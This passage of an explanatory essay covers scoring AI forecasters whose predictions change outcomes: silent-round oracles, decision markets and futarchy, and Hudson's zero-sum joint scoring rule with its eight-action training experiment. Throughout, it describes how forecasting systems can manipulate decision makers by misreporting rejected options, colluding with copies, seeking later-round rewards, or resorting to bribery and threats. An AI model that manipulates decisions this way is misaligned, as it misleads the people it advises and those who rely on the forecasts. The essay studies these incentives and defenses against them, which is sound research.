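That example also shows why withholding forecasts can be unacceptable. Nobody should keep a flood warning secret to improve a forecaster's incentives. A publisher could always publish forecasts in dangerous cases, but a forecaster who recognises those cases knows she will never be scored on them. Armstrong and O'Rourke also point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment in the silent rounds too, without having seen the answer.

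*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids the problem by confining silent rounds to the system's internal model of the world. The system always gives people its answer, but it chooses the answer that would score best in a model where nobody reads it. Everyone gets the warning, but there are no real silent rounds to check the model against. If the forecast is 10 and withdrawals are 12.5 per cent, a system that correctly estimates g as 0.5 infers that b is 10, while one that estimates g as 0.3 infers that b is 11. Designers who can't accept real silence may therefore prefer to score forecasters against one another or ask for forecasts conditional on a decision, though these methods also have problems.

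Withholding a forecast can also change what people do. Depositors who are used to a weekly forecast may assume the worst when none appears, and the rounds without one would then show more withdrawals than if there had never been forecasts. Announcing that a random draw decided to withhold the forecast should help, provided people believe it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke note that ordinary scoring is adequate if the best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it, so questions like this don't need silent rounds. In the coin example, "heads is more likely than tails" is the best answer either way, even though the exact percentage depends on the forecast. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely possibility makes it likely, as with a rumour about a solvent bank. A publisher could reserve silent rounds for these questions.

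The most serious objection to long-running use is that a forecaster may care about later rounds. If her false alarm this week causes a bank to close, next week's question about that bank is easy, and she gets an excellent score if that round is silent. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this problem by assuming that the oracle is switched off before anyone reads its answer and maximizes only its reward in the current round. That assumption doesn't hold for a human forecaster who expects to keep her job.

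People disagree about whether AI systems would pursue only the current round's reward. In the comments on the forum post about counterfactual oracles, one contributor says that most common training methods are known to optimise performance within a single round, at least roughly. Another finds it quite plausible that a system trained this way would still pursue later rewards, because systems that do so may be simpler or easier for training to find. Perfect scores in silent rounds wouldn't settle the question, since a forecaster that planned ahead would also try to do well in them.

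## Scoring forecasters against one another

If a regulator is the only person who hears a forecast, the forecast can affect the outcome only through what the regulator does next. The regulator can remove this influence by asking for conditional forecasts, which state what will happen under each possible response. A forecaster might say that a troubled bank has a 50 per cent chance of surviving if the regulator lends to it and a 25 per cent chance if the regulator arranges a merger. The forecast for a loan can't change what happens once the regulator has lent. The forecast from a silent round is a special case in which the response is to ignore the forecast.

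But the forecaster can now influence which response the regulator picks. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, explains the problem with an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010) that also applies to the bank. Suppose the bank has a 50 per cent chance of surviving with a loan and a 25 per cent chance with a merger, and the forecaster receives the logarithmic score for the response the regulator chooses. Scores closer to zero are better. If she forecasts both honestly, the regulator lends and her average score is −0.69. If she puts the loan's chance at 20 per cent and is honest about the merger, the regulator arranges the merger and her average score is −0.56. She gains because the result of the merger is easier to predict, but the bank's chance of survival halves. Nobody can test her false forecast against an outcome, because the regulator never makes the loan.

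Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule can prevent this when a single forecaster advises a decision maker who always takes the response with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so it pays as much for correctly predicting failure as for correctly predicting survival. An asymmetric rule could pay more when the bank survives, but someone would then have to decide how much every possible outcome is worth.

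### Taking the worse option on purpose

The first remedy was to choose the response at random. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a scheme in which the decision maker gives every response some chance of being chosen, and the forecaster's score is divided by the chance of the one chosen. If the regulator lends with a probability of 95 per cent and arranges a merger with a probability of 5 per cent, a score after a merger is multiplied by 20 and a score after a loan by about 1.05. The two forecasts then count equally on average, whichever response is more likely. The false forecast of 20 per cent for the loan would lower the forecaster's average total by about 0.22 and gain her nothing.

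Chen and colleagues also proved that honesty about every response can be strictly best for a forecaster only if every response has a positive probability. Otherwise the forecaster could say anything about a response that never happens without affecting its score. So the regulator must sometimes arrange the merger even when it knows that a loan is twice as likely to save the bank.

Choosing bad responses less often makes the scheme more expensive. Suppose the regulator might owe $1,000 for a forecast before the adjustment and has a budget of $50,000. It must then choose every response with a probability of at least 2 per cent, so if there are ten possible responses, it can choose the best one with a probability of at most 82 per cent.

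A regulator may also refuse to carry out a disastrous response when the random draw selects it. If forecasters expect this, they again have a reason to lie, as Hudson and Treutlein note in *Conditional Prediction with Zero-Sum Training Solves Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*. Chen and colleagues concede that their example, in which a manager sometimes has to hire the slower of two software developers, is not credible.

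### Markets whose prices decide policy

The same problem affects proposals to choose policies by market prices. The economist Robin Hanson first posted the idea of decision markets in 1996, as he recalls in *My Best Idea* (2026). A market for each option estimates the outcome if that option is chosen, the decision maker compares the prices, and trades on the rejected options are void. Futarchy is a system in which a government or other organisation chooses its policies this way.

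Suppose the markets in the hiring example give developer A a 60 per cent chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80 per cent chance. A trader believes the right figures are 70 and 80. She can profit only by correcting A's price, and only if A gets the job. She therefore pushes B's price below 70, the manager hires A, and the market cancels her misleading trades on B.

Prices can also mislead when nobody is manipulating them. The blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) that conditional prices don't show what a decision causes. Suppose a central bank lends only when it has secret evidence that a bank is in serious trouble. Traders would then expect banks that receive loans to fail more often, even if the loans help. Hanson's reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, notes that prices conditional on random decisions solve the problem. Dynomight agrees that solutions exist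 but considers them painful. If only one decision in 100 is made at random, each market has a 99 per cent chance of being cancelled, so traders have little reason to study it unless the payments are about a hundred times as large.

Hanson writes that few organisations were willing to try decision markets until the last few years. Recent attempts to design them have run into difficulties. Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, report on a project that tried to build a group decision system from linked prediction markets. They could not find a way to reward people for revealing their reasoning without also exposing the system to damaging attacks. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* considers markets that approve a proposal if traders expect it to raise the value of an organisation's digital tokens, and concludes that a robust version needs at least some human reviewers.

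### Subtracting the rivals' scores

Hudson's solution doesn't require random decisions. Two or more forecasters give conditional forecasts, and each receives

score = her own score − average of the other forecasters' scores

The scores on the right all use the same proper scoring rule and concern the response the decision maker took. The results always add up to zero, so one forecaster can gain only if another loses.

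If two forecasters both report honestly about the bank, each earns −0.69 − (−0.69) = 0 after a loan and −0.56 − (−0.56) = 0 after a merger. Neither gains by steering the regulator towards the more predictable response or by making the outcome harder to predict, because both forecasters' scores change equally. Because a forecaster can't change her rival's score for a given response, her best forecast for that response is the honest one.

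In the hiring example, the trader profited by improving on a starting price that was less accurate for A than for B. If she is instead scored against a rival who knows as much as she does, she has no such gap to exploit.

The forecasters might still both tell the same lie. If both say that a loan has a 20 per cent chance of working, the regulator arranges the merger and both score zero. Hudson prevents this with the *optimistic-max* decision rule, under which the decision maker judges each response by the most favourable forecast it receives and chooses the best. If one forecaster goes back to saying 50 per cent, the regulator makes the loan, and that forecaster gains about 0.22 while her rival loses as much. Exaggerating also lowers a forecaster's score. If she claims that the merger has a 90 per cent chance of success, the regulator arranges it, but she loses about 1.19 to an honest rival.

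Hudson's main theorem generalises this example. In every equilibrium (where no forecaster can gain by changing only her own forecasts), the decision maker takes the response that is truly best and all forecasters report honestly about it.

When two forecasters disagree, a regulator may not want to ignore the more pessimistic one. Hudson proves that averaging their forecasts also works if there are only two forecasters and the decision maker's preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition. With three forecasters, averaging can fail. Suppose a loan would save the bank 90 per cent of the time and a merger 80 per cent, but all three forecasters say 10 per cent for the loan and 80 for the merger. Even if one of them changes her forecasts to 100 for the loan and 0 for the merger, the averages are 40 and 53, so the regulator still arranges the merger. No forecaster acting alone can gain by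 exposing the false forecast for the loan. Hudson shows that occasionally leaving a randomly chosen forecaster out of the average solves this problem.

The zero-sum rule gives forecasters no reason to lie about responses that the regulator rejects, but also little reason to be accurate about them. Only a large error is risky, because a rival can sometimes make the misjudged response look attractive enough that the regulator chooses it, and the rival then wins. To get honest forecasts for several responses, the regulator can choose at random among those it finds acceptable. Unlike in the scheme of Chen and colleagues, it never has to risk choosing a disastrous response.

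The responses also have to be specific. "Lend to the bank" leaves open how much to lend and what to tell the public, and a forecast could still influence those choices. The list of specific responses could be very long, but the regulator can repeatedly split it in half and ask which half leads to the better result. With 1,024 responses, this takes ten comparisons.

Hudson also proves, in a uniqueness theorem, that any symmetric scoring rule with these properties must be zero-sum. *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, Hudson's longer account of the work, adds the condition that honesty must be strictly best once the response is fixed. Without this condition, a designer could alter the rule in situations that never occur in equilibrium. Hudson concludes that AI systems are very unlikely to accidentally acquire an incentive for honest conditional forecasts.

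The theorem doesn't rule out asymmetric rules. In a comment on Hudson and Treutlein's post, Caspar Oesterheld suggested a simpler arrangement in which one forecaster recommends a response and is rewarded according to how well things turn out. A second forecaster predicts the result of that response and is scored with an ordinary proper scoring rule. The regulator follows the recommendation regardless of the prediction, so the second forecaster can't influence the choice. This works even if the two forecasters have different information.

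Hudson objected that this requires the regulator to specify what it values. Oesterheld replied that the regulator only has to judge the one outcome that occurs, whereas the zero-sum rule requires it to compare whole probability distributions. In a longer account, Hudson also raises the concern that an AI system rewarded according to the decision maker's later satisfaction might resort to bribery or threats.

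### A test with eight actions

Hudson tested the rule by training neural networks to forecast in a small artificial world with eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. Another network, with random settings, determined the true probability of each outcome. A simulated decision maker with randomly generated preferences favoured actions whose forecasts it preferred, but gave every action some chance of being chosen.

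During training, the forecasting network received credit for the effect of its forecasts on the decision, so it could learn to manipulate that decision. Hudson compared ordinary scoring with two versions of the zero-sum rule. In the exact version, the network competed against an identical copy of itself. In the other, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to produce two slightly different forecasts, which competed against each other.

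Under ordinary scoring, the network became the most accurate about the actions the decision maker took, but its accuracy across all eight actions improved early and then fell sharply. The decision maker's results stopped improving at about the same time. Under both zero-sum versions, accuracy and the decision maker's results kept rising. The manipulation under ordinary scoring also reinforced itself. The worse a forecast for an action was, the more the network gained from steering the decision maker away from that action, and the weaker its incentive to correct the forecast.

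In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. The exact version worked about as well as removing the credit for influencing the decision. This is expected, because identical copies always have a score difference of zero, so changing the decision gains them nothing. The version with two slightly different forecasts removed the manipulation faster and more completely. Hudson suggests that the more accurate forecast in each pair had an incentive to get its action chosen, which exposed the errors in the other.

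These results support the basic mechanism, but they don't directly test the main theorem, which assumes that the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. In the experiments, every action had some chance of being chosen, so a bad forecast about any of them could eventually lower the forecaster's score. Hudson also ran a version in which only the better half of the actions could be chosen, and found no major change. All the competing forecasts came from the same network, so the experiments provide little evidence about forecasters with different knowledge.

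### When forecasters know different things

The main theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose one forecaster knows nothing about the bank and says 50 per cent for every response, while the other knows that the chances are 50 per cent with a loan and 25 per cent with a merger. The regulator averages their forecasts and chooses the response with the higher average. If the informed forecaster is honest, the regulator lends and she scores zero. If she says 20 per cent for the loan, the averages are 35 for the loan and 37.5 for the merger, so the regulator arranges the merger and she gains 0.13. Because her rival doesn't know the true probabilities, the rival's score no longer cancels the benefit she gets from a more predictable outcome.

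The optimistic-max rule has another weakness when forecasters make honest mistakes. If ten forecasters make independent, normally distributed errors, the most favourable forecast is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too high. The regulator will therefore tend to prefer the responses that forecasters understand least. Hudson points out that small errors lead at worst to a nearly optimal choice, but forecasters in a crisis may make large errors.

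Private information also changes what an honest forecaster should report. Her forecast of a loan's effect is scored only if the regulator chooses the loan, and she can infer something from that choice about what the other forecasters know. She should therefore forecast what will happen if the others' information leads the regulator to choose a loan, which may differ from what a loan would do in general. Decision markets have the same problem when traders know that a central bank lends only to banks in trouble.

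Hudson searched for a rule that works with private information and now doubts that one exists. One possibility is to let forecasters revise their public forecasts repeatedly until they agree. Hudson conjectures that some rule would lead them to the best combination of what they all know, but has been unable to rule out that they would mislead each other early and profit later. They could also herd, because they would see one another's forecasts throughout.

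Using two copies of one AI model ensures that both have the same information. But each copy must treat the other's forecast as fixed. If a copy realises that the other will always report the same thing, it will expect a score of zero whatever it reports, so it will have no incentive to be honest. Hudson describes preventing this reasoning as an open problem.

Copies also share all their errors. If both put the chance of a run at 60 per cent when it is really 10, both score zero, as they would if they were right. Different models might expose some of each other's mistakes, although even models from different companies share many errors. But different models also have different information, so the theorem no longer applies. A designer therefore can't use varied models to reduce shared errors and still expect the zero-sum rule to keep their forecasts honest.

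Forecasters could also collude. Two forecasters can't both raise their scores this way, because the scores add up to zero, but neither loses points if both tell the same lie. If both would profit from the bank's failure, they could agree to discourage the loan. Either could gain 0.22 points by breaking the agreement, but she may keep to it if the bank's failure is worth more to her. A commenter on Hudson and Treutlein's post argued that AI models could not collude often during training, because training would correct any forecasts that scored badly. This argument is weaker for models that collude only rarely, or only after training.

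### Public forecasts and forecasters who trade

Most stampedes have no single decision maker whose response forecasters could take as given. In a bank run, for example, thousands of depositors read the forecast, and their withdrawals are the outcome. Hudson's longer account extends the zero-sum rule to this case. One forecaster, chosen in advance, publishes first. The others see her forecast and submit their own, which stay hidden until the outcome is known.

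If her forecast is not a fixed point, the others can predict the outcome it will cause and outscore her. In equilibrium she therefore publishes a fixed point, if one exists, and the others repeat it. She doesn't prefer one fixed point to another. In the newspaper example, where the fixed points are 10, 60 and 90 per cent, she no longer gains by announcing that a run is certain, but she is as willing to publish 90 as 10.

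In the bank model with g = 1.2, the only fixed point is 100 per cent withdrawals. A forecaster scored under the zero-sum rule would therefore predict that every depositor will leave, and all of them would. A forecaster rewarded only for silent rounds would publish a forecast of 10 per cent, and withdrawals would stop at 16 per cent. So for public forecasts, the zero-sum rule removes the reward for exaggeration but doesn't prevent a self-fulfilling run. Hudson calls this use of the rule second-best because it doesn't protect the people who rely on the forecasts.

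The rule can do more harm if forecasters also trade. A commenter on Hudson's longer account described a forecaster who bribes a leading presidential candidate to drop out and then bets on the opponent. Hudson agreed that forecasters who can act on the world have this incentive, but replied that a predictive model can by default only make predictions. A trading program or an investment fund can also place trades.

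Suppose two funds both believe there is a 10 per cent chance of a run, and one of them can start a run by withdrawing its own deposits. Under the ordinary Brier penalty, an honest forecast receives an average penalty of 0.09. Announcing 100 per cent and then starting the run reduces the penalty to zero, a gain of 0.09. Under the zero-sum rule, the fund also benefits from its rival's mistake. If the rival still says 10 per cent, the fund gains 0.81, nine times as much.

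Forecasters can also have a stake in the decision. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (Monroe and Waggoner, 2024) describes a system in which the same people forecast the effects of several projects and vote on which to carry out. Every project has some chance of being selected, and the system divides forecasting scores by that chance, as Chen and colleagues proposed, so that people have no reason to vote for a project just to earn more from their forecasts. The penalties for bad forecasts are also large compared with what any one person could gain by swaying the decision.

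Monroe and Waggoner prove that, with two projects, the result approaches the best possible as each person's stake shrinks relative to the total benefit. If the total benefit grows to 32 times its former size while the largest individual stake stays the same, the guaranteed limit on the loss, as a share of the best result, falls to about a quarter of what it was. The guarantee is weak when one participant has a very large stake, as a fund betting heavily against a bank would. It covers people who care which project wins, but not traders who can change a project's outcome after the vote.
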